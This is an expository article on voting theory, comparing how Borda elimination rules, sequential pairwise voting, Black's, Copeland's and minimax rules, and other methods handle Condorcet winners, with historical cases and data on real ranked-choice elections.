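- The removals depend only on the current Borda scores.
- The rule treats all candidates alike.
- Copying the whole electorate any number of times doesn't change the removals.
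- Unless all the scores are equal, the rule removes everyone with the lowest score but keeps at least one candidate.

Some rules eliminate candidates in rounds based on their scores and declare a tie if all the remaining candidates have equal scores. Goto and Nakada prove that such a rule satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion exactly when it never removes a candidate with an above-average score.

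One direction follows from the proof for Nanson's rule. The other holds because a Borda score doesn't show how a candidate's votes are spread over the pairwise contests. In both of the following elections, the Borda scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C.

| Ranking | First election | Second election |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 3 | 1 |
| B > A > C | 0 | 3 |
| B > C > A | 2 | 0 |
| C > A > B | 0 | 1 |

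A is the Condorcet winner of the first election, the five-voter profile in which the Borda count fails. B is the Condorcet winner of the second, beating A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1. The Borda scores are the same in both elections, so a rule that uses only the scores must remove the same candidates in both. If it removes A, whose 6 points are above the average of 5, it removes the Condorcet winner of the first election. If it removes only C, a majority vote between A and B then elects the Condorcet winner in each election.

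The general proof constructs such a profile for any candidate X with an above-average score. X's centred score is positive, so it can be split into positive margins, one over each rival. The margins between rivals can be chosen so that each rival keeps its own centred score, because all the centred scores add up to zero. Multiplying everything by a suitable whole number turns the margins into even integers, and every table of even margins arises from some profile. In that profile, X is the Condorcet winner, and the centred scores are a multiple of the original ones. A rule that removed X in the original profile must therefore remove X in this one too.

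This excludes some natural shortcuts, such as holding a final between the two candidates with the highest Borda scores. In the ten-voter profile where Y and Z score 19, X scores 18 and W scores 4, such a rule would remove X, the Condorcet winner, because three candidates have above-average scores and only two can advance. By the theorem, any satisfactory rule of this kind removes at least the candidates that Baldwin's rule would remove in the same round, and at most those that Nanson's rule would remove. Many rules fall between these limits, including one that follows Baldwin's rule when the number of remaining candidates is odd and the strict Nanson rule when it is even.

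None of these rules satisfies reinforcement. Meeting the Condorcet winner criterion already rules it out for some of them, but Goto and Nakada's counterexample also applies to Borda elimination rules that fail the criterion.

| Ranking | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 3 | 0 |
| B > C > A | 2 | 0 |
| C > A > B | 1 | 0 |
| B > A > C | 0 | 4 |
| C > B > A | 0 | 4 |
| A > C > B | 0 | 4 |
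| **All voters** | **6** | **12** |

In the first district, A and B have 7 points each and C has 4. C goes out, and A beats B by 4 to 2. In the second district, all three candidates have 12 points, so all three win. A is the only candidate who wins in both districts, so reinforcement requires the combined electorate to elect A alone. But in the combined electorate, A and B have 19 points each and C has 16. C goes out again, and B beats A by 10 to 8.

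The second district's votes form a majority cycle and add equally to all three Borda scores, so they don't affect the first round. But they favor B over A by 8 to 4, which decides the election once C is eliminated. Goto and Nakada therefore replace reinforcement with a weaker requirement for each round, which Baldwin's rule and both forms of Nanson's rule satisfy. Among other things, it requires the combined electorate to remove a candidate in the first round if both districts would.

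### Marquette and Melbourne

Few public elections have used these rules. *Nanson's voting method* (Gruber, 2025) recounts the experience of Marquette, Michigan, which adopted Nanson's system for city elections in 1918. Clarence Hoag and George Hallett, quoted by Schulze, wrote in 1926 that they knew of no other city using it. Wakefield, also in Michigan, had adopted the system but never used it, because of doubts about its constitutionality.

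Marquette reversed the usual points, giving 1 for a first choice, 2 for a second and 3 for a third, and removed candidates whose totals were above the average. A candidate with exactly the average survived, so this was the strict Nanson rule. A voter who marked only one candidate gave the other two 2.5 points each.

Only three elections before the system's repeal in 1933 had enough candidates to need the count. In the first, in 1920, officials rejected at least 100 ballots because voters found the form confusing. In 1928, Ralph Eldredge won a contest for city commissioner, and William Janzen, supposedly the weakest candidate, finished just ahead of Simon Anderson. Many people suspected that Eldredge's and Janzen's supporters had agreed to rank each other's candidate second to push Anderson down, but nobody proved it. The guarantee for Condorcet winners applies to the rankings on the ballots,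 so it offers no protection if voters misreport their preferences. Anderson won in 1932 and immediately announced he would seek the system's repeal. Critics also called it costly and hard to understand.

According to Gruber, the winner in each of the three elections also had the most first choices. Plurality would therefore have elected the same people if voters' first choices had been the same, so Marquette's elections provide no example of Nanson's rule electing a Condorcet winner whom plurality would have missed.

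The University of Melbourne introduced what it called the Nanson system in December 1925. Baldwin (1926) described the procedure in *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election*. It removed only the lowest candidate in each round, a method now called Baldwin's rule. Nanson had removed several candidates at once to save counting, but the university instead recorded all the pairwise votes in one table, so each further round required only crossing out a row and a column and adding up the rest. The instructions told officials to look first for a candidate with more than half of the votes in every contest, so they could find a Condorcet winner without any eliminations.

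The first elections had 1,550 ballots and six candidates for the University Council, and 688 ballots and nine candidates for another committee. About 12 people needed 13 hours to process the ballots, and spent a third of that time opening envelopes and checking voters' names. Baldwin considered the method practical for up to ten candidates. The number of pairs of candidates grows from 15 with six candidates to 45 with ten.

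For longer lists, he proposed a preliminary count to reduce the field to ten. With up to five places to fill, this count worked like instant runoff in reverse. Officials repeatedly set aside the candidate with the most first places and rejected the last one left. A Condorcet winner survives this count too. If it is one of the last two candidates left, it has more first places than its opponent, so officials set it aside and reject the opponent. The university kept the Nanson system until 1983.

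After Alaska's 2022 election, the law professor Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin proposed a similar reform called Total Vote Runoff. It elects any candidate with a majority of first places and otherwise removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score. On Alaska's ballots, Begich's margins add up to 46,007, Peltola's to −3,168 and Palin's to −42,839. The rule would therefore have removed Palin first, and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final.

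## Pairwise votes in sequence, and rules for majority cycles

Committees and legislatures often eliminate options by direct majority votes, without any scores. In sequential pairwise voting, voters choose between the first two candidates on a fixed list, the loser is eliminated, and the winner faces the next candidate on the list. Whoever wins the last vote wins the election. Voters don't have to write down a full ranking because they choose between only two candidates at a time.

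Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, call a sequence of pairwise votes the amendment procedure. In a parliament, where the candidates are versions of a proposal, members vote first between the amended bill and the original, then between the winner and the status quo, which by convention comes last. Brams and Fishburn describe the procedure as the only widely used rule that satisfies the Condorcet winner criterion, and as highly manipulable.

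### A Condorcet winner wins in any order

If voters always follow their true rankings, a Condorcet winner wins every vote it takes part in, because it beats every other candidate. It therefore wins overall wherever it is on the list. A Condorcet loser drops out in the first vote it takes part in, so it never wins.

The table below traces two orders in the four-candidate example.

| Order | First vote | Second vote | Third vote |
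|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B beats A 13–8 | C beats B 11–10 | C beats D 14–7 |
| C, D, A, B | C beats D 14–7 | C beats A 13–8 | C beats B 11–10 |

C, the Condorcet winner, wins both times. B and D never meet in either order, so B's 21–0 majority over D has no effect.

### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

When there is no Condorcet winner, the order of the votes can decide the result. In the three-voter cycle, let A be an amended bill, B the original bill and C the status quo. The voters rank them A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. The amended bill beats the original 2 to 1, then loses to the status quo 2 to 1. No bill passes, although two of the three voters prefer the original bill to the status quo. An opponent of a bill can therefore defeat it by proposing an amendment that beats the original bill but loses to the status quo.

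In a three-way cycle, the last candidate on the list always wins. The winner of the first vote has beaten one rival, and since every candidate in the cycle loses to one of the others, it must lose to the last. Whoever sets the order can choose the winner by putting that candidate last.

The same method works with more candidates if the organiser can arrange them all in a chain in which each one beats the next. If they enter the election from the bottom of the chain upwards, each newcomer beats the current winner, so the candidate at the top wins. Brams and Fishburn give a 13-voter profile that shows how bad the result can be.

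| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > D > B > C |
| 3 | C > A > D > B |
| 6 | B > C > A > D |

D beats B by 7 to 6, B beats C by 10 to 3, and C beats A by 9 to 4. If the voting order is A, C, B, D, then C eliminates A, B eliminates C, and D eliminates B. D wins, even though all 13 voters rank A above D, because A is eliminated in the first vote and the two are never compared.

The other three candidates can win too. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, so the order D, C, B, A elects A. The order D, A, C, B elects B, and the order B, D, A, C elects C.

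### Voters who look ahead

Voters may not follow their true rankings if they can foresee the result of a vote. In the example of the bill, the voter who ranks A>B>C likes the amended bill best but knows that it would lose to the status quo. Voting for the original bill instead helps it win the first vote, and it then beats the status quo. The first vote, between A and B, therefore decides whether the final result is C or B.

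The status quo, last on the list, wins under sincere voting but loses when voters look ahead. Brams and Fishburn show that the last candidate loses under strategic voting in every order of this cycle. The organiser can still choose the winner, but needs a different order. To elect A, for example, the organiser puts B last, because A beats B. More generally, Barberà and Gerber show that any candidate strategic voters elect under some order also wins under some order in which it comes first.

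A Condorcet winner still wins whatever the voting order. Working backwards from the last vote shows why. If the Condorcet winner is in the last vote, a majority supports it and it wins. In the vote before that, voters know which final winner each outcome leads to, so they are in effect choosing between two final winners. If one of these is the Condorcet winner, a majority votes for the outcome that leads to it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier vote, and if the Condorcet winner has not yet entered, both outcomes lead to its victory.

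Barberà and Gerber also prove the converse: if there is no Condorcet winner, at least two candidates can win, depending on the order. For simple majority voting, the result rests on these assumptions:

- The number of voters is odd, nobody abstains, and nobody is indifferent between two candidates.
- Everyone knows the order and the other voters' rankings.
- In each vote, everyone supports the option that leads to the final winner they prefer.

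The last assumption excludes situations in which everyone votes for the same unpopular candidate because no single voter could change the result.

The assumption about knowledge matters most in close contests. In the four-candidate example, when the order is A, B, C, D, candidate C normally beats B by 11 to 10 in the second vote. Suppose one of the five voters who rank A>C>B>D wrongly believes C would then lose to D. D is this voter's last choice, so the voter supports B, who wins by 11 to 10 and goes on to beat D. C, the Condorcet winner, loses because one voter was mistaken, whereas sincere voting would have elected C without anyone knowing the others' preferences.

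The voting threshold also matters, because requiring more than a simple majority can elect the Condorcet loser. Suppose that a candidate needs two thirds of the votes, or 14 out of 21, to defeat one who comes later on the list. If A, the Condorcet loser, comes last, A wins as the status quo because no more than 13 voters prefer any rival to A. Barberà and Gerber compare all possible quotas and find that simple majority makes the order of the candidates irrelevant in the largest set of preference profiles.

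Looking ahead does prevent one bad result. In the 13-voter profile, with the order A, C, B, D, strategic voters elect C instead of D. The six voters who rank B first support C against B in the second vote, because B would go on to lose to D. D cannot win under strategic voting in any order. Barberà and Gerber show that a strategic winner must beat each rival or beat someone else who beats that rival. D fails this test against A, because D loses to A and the only candidate D beats is B, who also loses to A. Any candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate fails in the same way, since anyone who loses to the lower candidate also loses to the higher one.

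Many European parliaments use a different method, the successive procedure, which lacks this protection. Members vote on whether to accept the first option on the list. If they reject it, they vote on the second, and so on. The last option wins if they reject all the others. Suppose the 13 voters consider D, B, A and C in that order. If they rejected both D and B, C would win, since C beats A. In the vote on B, they would therefore accept B, because 10 of them prefer B to C. So the vote on D is a choice between D and B, and D wins by 7 to 6, although everyone prefers A to D. A Condorcet winner still wins under this procedure if voters look ahead. When there is none, the organiser can obtain every result that the amendment procedure allows, and sometimes others.

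### Black's, Copeland's and minimax rules

Other rules satisfy the criterion without depending on the order of the votes. Black's rule, from his 1958 book, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins, much like Llull's method of counting dots. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest.

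Black's rule satisfies the criterion by definition. Under Copeland's rule, a Condorcet winner has m − 1 wins and nobody else can have more than m − 2. Under minimax, a Condorcet winner has no defeats and everyone else has at least one. The rules therefore differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, as in the 13-voter profile.

| | Borda score | Pairwise wins | Worst defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 24 | 2 | by 5 votes, to C |
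| **B** | 22 | 1 | by 1 vote, to A and to D |
| **C** | 21 | 2 | by 7 votes, to B |
| **D** | 11 | 1 | by 13 votes, to A |

Black's rule elects A, Copeland's rule produces a tie between A and C, and minimax elects B. Copeland's rule does not count the size of each victory, so ties are common, and every three-candidate cycle produces a three-way tie. Brams and Fishburn suggest that C is the natural choice between A and C, because 9 of the 13 voters prefer C to A. But 10 of the 13 prefer B to C, so C loses under minimax.

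Black's rule elects A only because D is running, though every voter ranks D below A. If D withdrew, A would have 11 Borda points, B 16 and C 12, so B would win and A would finish last. Brams and Fishburn remark that one might suspect A's supporters of nominating D to raise A's score. Minimax, Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule all elect B with or without D.

If pairwise contests can end in ties, Copeland's rule may reject a weak Condorcet winner. Brams and Fishburn give an example with four voters, who rank the candidates X>Y>A>B>C, X>Y>B>A>C, C>B>A>X>Y and Y>A>C>B>X. X beats Y by 3 to 1 and ties with the other three, so it has one win and no defeats. Y beats A, B and C, so it has three wins and one defeat. Y wins whether the rule counts wins alone or wins minus defeats. This does not violate the criterion, because X is only a weak Condorcet winner.

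Minimax has a more serious flaw, because it can elect a Condorcet loser.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A > B > C > D |
| 2 | B > C > A > D |
| 1 | C > A > B > D |
| 1 | D > A > B > C |
| 1 | D > B > C > A |
| 2 | D > C > A > B |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6 to 3. D loses to all three, but only by 5 to 4. D's worst defeat is by one vote and everyone else's is by three, so minimax elects D, even though five of the nine voters rank D last.

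Neither Copeland's rule nor Black's can elect a Condorcet loser, because such a candidate has no pairwise wins and never wins the Borda count. But Black's rule comes close if a fifth candidate, E, joins the election immediately below D on every ballot. D then has 21 Borda points, A, B and C have 19 each, and E has 12. There is still no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule elects D, although A, B and C each beat both D and E. D's win over E is the only reason it is no longer the Condorcet loser. Copeland's rule does not elect D, because A, B and C have three wins each and D has one.

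With three candidates, minimax has an advantage in avoiding the no-show paradox, in which a voter does better by staying at home. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) shows that a rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion, and gives the same result if every voter is copied the same number of times, can avoid the paradox only if it always chooses from the minimax winners.

### Combining Borda scores with the criterion

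Young and Levenglick called Black's rule "somewhat ad hoc" in 1978, because Black had combined two methods without first asking which properties a good rule should have. In *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, Barberà and Bossert (2025) identify a set of properties that only Black's rule satisfies.

If every voter ranks X and Y next to each other, the one a majority prefers also has the higher Borda score. Borda and Condorcet can disagree about the pair only when some voters rank other candidates between them. Suppose X and Y each get one point from every voter who ranks them above the other, plus one point for each candidate in between on that ballot. The difference between their point totals is the difference between their Borda scores.

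In the 13-voter profile, seven voters rank A above B with D in between, and six rank B above A with C in between. The totals are 7 + 7 = 14 for A and 6 + 6 = 12 for B, so A leads by two points, which matches the Borda scores of 24 and 22.

Barberà and Bossert proved that a rule for ranking all the candidates has the following four properties exactly when it ranks a Condorcet winner alone at the top and, if there is none, ranks the candidates by their Borda scores.

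- A Condorcet winner, if there is one, ranks above everyone else.
- Suppose that all the voters who put other candidates between X and Y agree on which of the two is better. If there is no Condorcet winner, the rule ranks X and Y by the totals described above.
- Suppose that X moves down one place on a ballot where it is above Y and up one place on a ballot where it is below Y, without passing Y on either. If there is no Condorcet winner before or after the change, X and Y keep their relative order.
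- Suppose that new candidates enter above all the existing ones on every ballot. If there is no Condorcet winner before or after they enter, the existing candidates keep their relative order.

The second and third properties are enough to characterise the Borda count if they apply to all profiles, rather than only to those that lack a Condorcet winner. Each pair of moves removes one candidate from between X and Y on each of two ballots. Repeating this eventually produces a profile to which the second property applies.

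Black's rule needs the fourth property because the moves can create a Condorcet winner. To compare A and B in the 13-voter profile, one can move A below D on ballots that rank A>D>B>C and above C on ballots that rank B>C>A>D. After three such pairs of moves, A beats C by 7 to 6 and is the Condorcet winner, so the third property no longer applies. Placing a majority cycle of new candidates at the top of the ballots prevents this, because each new candidate loses to another new one and all the existing candidates lose to the new ones.

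The theorem identifies the principles behind Black's rule, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who objects to D's influence on the contest between A and B, because the second property already requires the rule to count the candidates between them.

Combining the two methods can also increase the gain from strategic voting. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures how many extra copies of an honest ballot a voter would need to gain as much as by misreporting. With four or more candidates and an odd number n of voters, this number can reach n − 1 under Black's rule, the maximum for any rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion. Under the Borda count, it grows with the number of candidates, not voters. Under Black's rule, a single dishonest ballot can create a Condorcet winner, who then wins regardless of the Borda scores.

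### The rules compared

The table assumes three or more candidates and sincere voting. For rules that eliminate candidates in rounds, the first candidate eliminated counts as last.

| Rule | Satisfies the criterion? | Can place a Condorcet winner last? | Can elect a Condorcet loser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes |
| Veto | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | No | No | No |
| All other positional rules | No | Yes | Yes |
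| Plurality with runoff | No | Yes | No |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes | No |
| Coombs' rule, both versions | No | Yes | No |
| Baldwin's rule and Total Vote Runoff | Yes | No | No |
| Nanson's rule, both forms | Yes | No | No |
| Sequential pairwise voting | Yes | No | No |
| Black's rule | Yes | No | No |
| Copeland's rule | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grossi's Condorcet rule | Yes | No | Yes, in a tie |
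| Maximal lotteries | Yes, with probability 1 | No | No |

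## How often each rule elects the Condorcet winner

One counterexample proves that a rule fails the Condorcet winner criterion, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails. The usual measure is Condorcet efficiency, the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet winner, given that one exists. A rule that satisfies the criterion has an efficiency of 100%. The efficiency of any other rule depends on which profiles are likely, so it can change a lot with the assumptions about voters.

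### Two models of random elections

Researchers have mostly used two models. Under impartial culture, each voter independently picks a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (McCune and Wilson, 2026) compares this to rolling a die when there are three candidates. Under impartial anonymous culture, every way of dividing the voters among the rankings is equally likely.

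With three voters and three candidates, for example, impartial culture has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely cases, because it matters who casts which ballot. Impartial anonymous culture counts only how many voters have each ranking, which leaves 56 cases.

| | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 216 | 56 |
| All three voters have the same ranking | 6 (2.8%) | 6 (10.7%) |
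| Majority cycle | 12 (5.6%) | 2 (3.6%) |
| Three different first choices, but no cycle | 36 (16.7%) | 6 (10.7%) |

If two voters share a first choice, that candidate is the Condorcet winner and wins under plurality. If all three first choices differ, plurality produces a three-way tie, which counts here as a failure if a Condorcet winner exists. Plurality therefore elects the Condorcet winner in 168 of 204 cases (82.4%) under impartial culture and in 48 of 54 (88.9%) under impartial anonymous culture.

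The models differ even in large electorates. Under impartial culture, each of the six rankings has very nearly a sixth of the voters, so every election is close. Under impartial anonymous culture, one ranking may have half the voters and another almost none.

A Condorcet winner is likely to exist under both models. Under impartial culture, A's margins against B and C have a correlation of 1/3, because a voter who ranks A high tends to rank it above both. In a large electorate, A beats both rivals with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304, so the probability that one of the three candidates does is three times that, about 0.912. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for any number of candidates. Under impartial anonymous culture, the probability is 15/16, or 0.9375.

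### Three candidates and a large electorate

The table gives each rule's Condorcet efficiency with three candidates as the number of voters grows without limit.

| Rule | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| Veto | 75.7% | 63.0% |
| Borda count | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Instant runoff, plurality with runoff | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Coombs' rule, without the stopping rule | 96.3% | 97.0% |
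| Baldwin's and Nanson's rules | 100% | 100% |

Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, give the exact values for the positional rules under impartial anonymous culture: 119/135 for plurality, 17/27 for veto and 41/45 for the Borda count. They treat each possible division of the electorate as a point in a five-dimensional solid and measure the volume of the region where each rule elects the Condorcet winner. The figures for instant runoff and Coombs' rule come from formulas by Courtin and colleagues, with the results divided by 15/16 to exclude elections without a Condorcet winner.

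Under impartial culture, a rule's efficiency depends on how closely its scores follow the margins. Suppose that the three places earn 1, s and 0 points. A voter adds 1 or −1 to A's margin against B, and adds between −1 and 1 point to A's lead over B in the scores. Across all voters, the correlation between the margin and the lead is

√(2 / (3(1 − s + s²))).

This is 0.943 for the Borda count and 0.816 for both plurality and veto. Plurality and veto have equal efficiencies in the table because the formula gives the same value for s and 1 − s.

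Impartial anonymous culture breaks this symmetry because one candidate gets more than half of the first places in 9/16 of large three-candidate elections, whereas under impartial culture the probability of this approaches zero. Such a majority favourite is always the Condorcet winner, and plurality always elects it, while veto does not. Majority favourites make up 60% of Condorcet winners under impartial anonymous culture. Plurality elects only about 70% of the others, less than the 75.7% of Condorcet winners it elects under impartial culture.

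Under impartial anonymous culture, the Borda count leads plurality by only three percentage points, and the two rules often fail in different elections. From Wilson and Pritchard's figures, when there is a Condorcet winner, both rules elect that candidate in about 82% of elections, the Borda count alone does in about 9%, and plurality alone does in about 6%. The Condorcet winner wins under both plurality and veto in 53% of these elections, and therefore also wins under every positional rule, since a candidate who wins under those two wins under every set of points between them.

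With three candidates, instant runoff misses the Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first places. Reversing every ballot in such an election produces one in which veto elects the Condorcet loser. Under both models, a ranking and its reverse are equally likely, so the two failures have the same probability. Under impartial anonymous culture, they each occur in 17/576 of all elections, and instant runoff therefore fails in 3.1% of those that have a Condorcet winner. By the same argument, Coombs' rule misses the Condorcet winner as often as plurality elects the Condorcet loser, which is in 1/36 of all elections under the same model.

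The probability of electing a Condorcet loser falls quickly as the rule moves from plurality or veto toward the Borda count, according to figures that Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes calculated for 101 voters and Doi and Nakamura reprinted. Each row pairs two rules whose points for second place are equally far from the Borda count's 0.5.

| Points for second place | Probability | Points for second place | Probability |
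|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 0.047 | 1 (veto) | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.8 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.001 |

Giving each second-place ranking a tenth of a point roughly halves plurality's failure rate. The Borda count's probability is 0 under any model, but the other figures depend on the model.

### The best score for second place

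Under impartial culture with three candidates, the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner more often than any other positional rule. The expression 1 − s + s² is smallest at s = 1/2, the Borda count's value, so the correlation between scores and margins is highest there, and a higher correlation makes it more likely that the candidate with positive margins also leads in points. The Borda count is also the only positional rule that never puts a Condorcet winner last, but that property alone doesn't imply that it puts one first most often.

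Under impartial anonymous culture, the best value of s is lower. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker (2005), in *Which scoring rule maximizes Condorcet efficiency under IAC?*, found that it is about 0.37228, an irrational root of an equation of degree eight. This value gives an efficiency of 92.5%, compared with 91.1% for the Borda count. The best value is probably lower because majority favourites are so common in this model, and lowering s brings the rule closer to plurality, which always elects them.

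The Borda count is therefore the best positional rule in its guarantees, but not always in its Condorcet efficiency. The rule that beats it is only slightly more efficient, and elects a Condorcet loser in about 0.13% of elections. Wilson and Pritchard suggest that replacing the Borda count with this rule may not be worth the trouble.

### More candidates

Condorcet winners become rarer as candidates are added. In a large electorate under impartial culture, the probability that one exists falls from 91.2% with three candidates to 82.5% with four. Most rules also become less likely to elect the Condorcet winner when there is one.

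Merrill (1984), in *A Comparison of Efficiency of Multicandidate Electoral Systems*, simulated elections with 25 voters under impartial culture. The voting rules' Condorcet efficiencies, rounded to whole percentages, were as follows.

| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 79 | 69 | 62 | 52 | 43 |
| Plurality with runoff | 96 | 90 | 84 | 74 | 61 |
| Instant runoff | 96 | 93 | 89 | 85 | 78 |
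| Coombs' rule | 96 | 93 | 90 | 86 | 81 |
| Borda count | 91 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 84 |

With the fewest candidates, the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner less often than the elimination rules do. Its rate falls the least as candidates are added, and with ten candidates it is higher than any of theirs. The Borda count uses every comparison in a ranking, however long the ranking is. The rate for plurality with runoff falls faster than the rate for instant runoff because plurality with runoff eliminates all but two candidates after a single count of first choices.

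Plurality's efficiency also falls steeply under impartial anonymous culture. *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice* (2011) puts it at about 74% with four candidates, down from 88% with three. Four candidates allow 24 rankings, and dividing the voters at random among so many rankings rarely gives any candidate more than half of the first places. The probability of a majority favourite, whom plurality always elects, therefore drops from 56% to about 2%.

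### Voters and candidates in a policy space

Neither model includes political structure. A voter who ranks the left-wing candidate first is equally likely to rank the centrist or the right-wing candidate second. Spatial models instead place voters and candidates on a line or in a plane, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest.

The distance between the candidates strongly affects whether plurality and instant runoff elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with candidate M at 0.5, L at 0.5 − d and R at 0.5 + d, where d is at most 1/2. M is the median voter's favourite and so the Condorcet winner. M gets a share d of the first places, and L and R get (1 − d)/2 each, so M has the fewest if d is less than 1/3. If d is 0.2, M has 20% and L and R have 40% each, so plurality cannot elect M and instant runoff eliminates M first.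 The Borda count elects M with an average of 1.2 points per voter, against 0.9 each for L and R.

Merrill found the same effect in simulations with 201 voters and five candidates, represented as points in a plane. The first column below gives each rule's efficiency when the candidates were as widely spread as the voters, and the second when they were half as widely spread.

| Rule | Same spread as voters | Half the spread |
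|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 62% | 27% |
| Instant runoff | 84% | 41% |
| Borda count | 88% | 85% |
| Coombs' rule | 98% | 94% |

The centre squeeze affects instant runoff almost as badly as it affects plurality. Coombs' rule does well because a central candidate rarely has the most last-place votes.

The ranking of the rules changes with the model. Instant runoff is well ahead of the Borda count with three candidates under impartial culture, but far behind it when five candidates are clustered near the centre. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2011), in *Voting Paradoxes and Group Coherence*, reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of models. The Borda count isn't always the most efficient common rule, they find, but every other common rule they consider performs very poorly under some assumptions. They therefore recommend the Borda count when nothing is known beforehand about voters' preferences.

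McCune and Wilson simulated elections with 4,001 voters and three candidates, including some with electorates divided into two camps. More than 99% of the divided electorates had a Condorcet winner, a far larger share than in either model without political structure.

### How often real elections have a Condorcet winner

Voting records can replace these assumptions if voters ranked the candidates. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in three collections of elections and one collection of internet polls.

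| Ballots | Elections or polls | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004–2024, plus 28 votes of the American Psychological Association from 1998–2021 | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

Of the 1,936 elections, only 16 lacked a Condorcet winner. The internet polls are very different, and even those with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots for nine options. With so few voters, ties are common, and a single tie can prevent a candidate from being the Condorcet winner even without a majority cycle.

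The two American exceptions were both cycles. In the 2021 Minneapolis City Council election in Ward 2, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won under instant runoff, but minimax would have elected Arab, whose only defeat was by 15 votes. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won, and minimax would also have elected him.

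McCune and McCune also found two cycles among candidates who lost to a Condorcet winner, in the 2021 Democratic primaries for New York City Council districts 27 and 32.

These results depend partly on incomplete ballots, which, as in Burlington, don't count in a contest between two candidates the voter left unranked. Minneapolis let voters rank only three of the five candidates, so some could not record all their preferences. A cycle decided by 15 votes might disappear if every voter had ranked all five.

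The Scottish results call for more caution, because most of those elections filled three or four seats. McCune and Wilson point out that parties in such elections often run several candidates, so the ballots may look different from those for a single office. The 98.7% figure measures how often one candidate beat all the others, but it doesn't show whether voters thought of the election as a contest with a single winner.

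### How often rules miss the Condorcet winner

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) reports that instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 1.1% of 182 American elections, including Burlington's in 2009 and the election for Alaska's House vacancy in 2022. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a higher rate in a collection made up mostly of elections for several seats. Of its 1,171 elections, 1,158 had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff with full-length ballots would have failed to elect that candidate in 59 of them, or about 5%. In 52 of those 59, the Condorcet winner would still have lost under any limit on the number of candidates voters could rank.

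How often the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner depends on how it scores incomplete ballots. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) studied 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023, of which 419 had a Condorcet winner. It tested three ways of scoring a ballot that leaves some candidates out. The table shows the points each method gives the candidates when a voter ranks only three of five.

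| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Each unranked candidate | Condorcet winners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| Untreated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4.8% |
| Modified | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5.5% |

The averaged method shares the remaining points equally among the unranked candidates, so each gets the average of the points it would receive if the ballot were completed in every possible order. This method is the closest to the ordinary Borda count, because a candidate's score still depends only on the sum of its margins.

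The untreated method can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even with two candidates. In a 2018 election in San Leandro, California, Aguilar beat Thomas by 11,902 votes to 11,358. But more of Thomas's supporters than Aguilar's left the other candidate off their ballots, and a candidate left off a ballot got no points from it instead of one. The untreated method would have elected Thomas by 30,286 points to 30,226.

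Fox and Bruyns also tried two scoring rules with unequal steps in points between places, both with the averaged treatment of incomplete ballots. Doubling the points with each higher place failed to elect 2.6% of Condorcet winners, compared with 3.1% for the Borda count's equal steps. Increasing the step by one each time (1, 2, 4, 7 and so on) failed to elect 3.3%. The first result agrees with Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker's finding that smaller rewards for second place can increase efficiency, though it differs from the Borda count's result by only two elections.

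The averaged Borda count would have failed to elect the Condorcet winner in a 2022 election for the Alaska House of Representatives, in District 6. Sarah Vance had a majority, 4,960 of the 9,519 first-place votes, and beat Louis Flora by 608 votes and Ginger Bryant by 2,873. But Flora beat Bryant by 4,274 votes. Flora's margins add up to 3,666 and Vance's to 3,481, so the averaged count would have elected Flora. Of the 228 elections with a majority favourite, this was the only one in which that method would not have elected the favourite. Instant runoff did not elect the Condorcet winner in Burlington or in Alaska's election for the House vacancy, but all the Borda variants would have.

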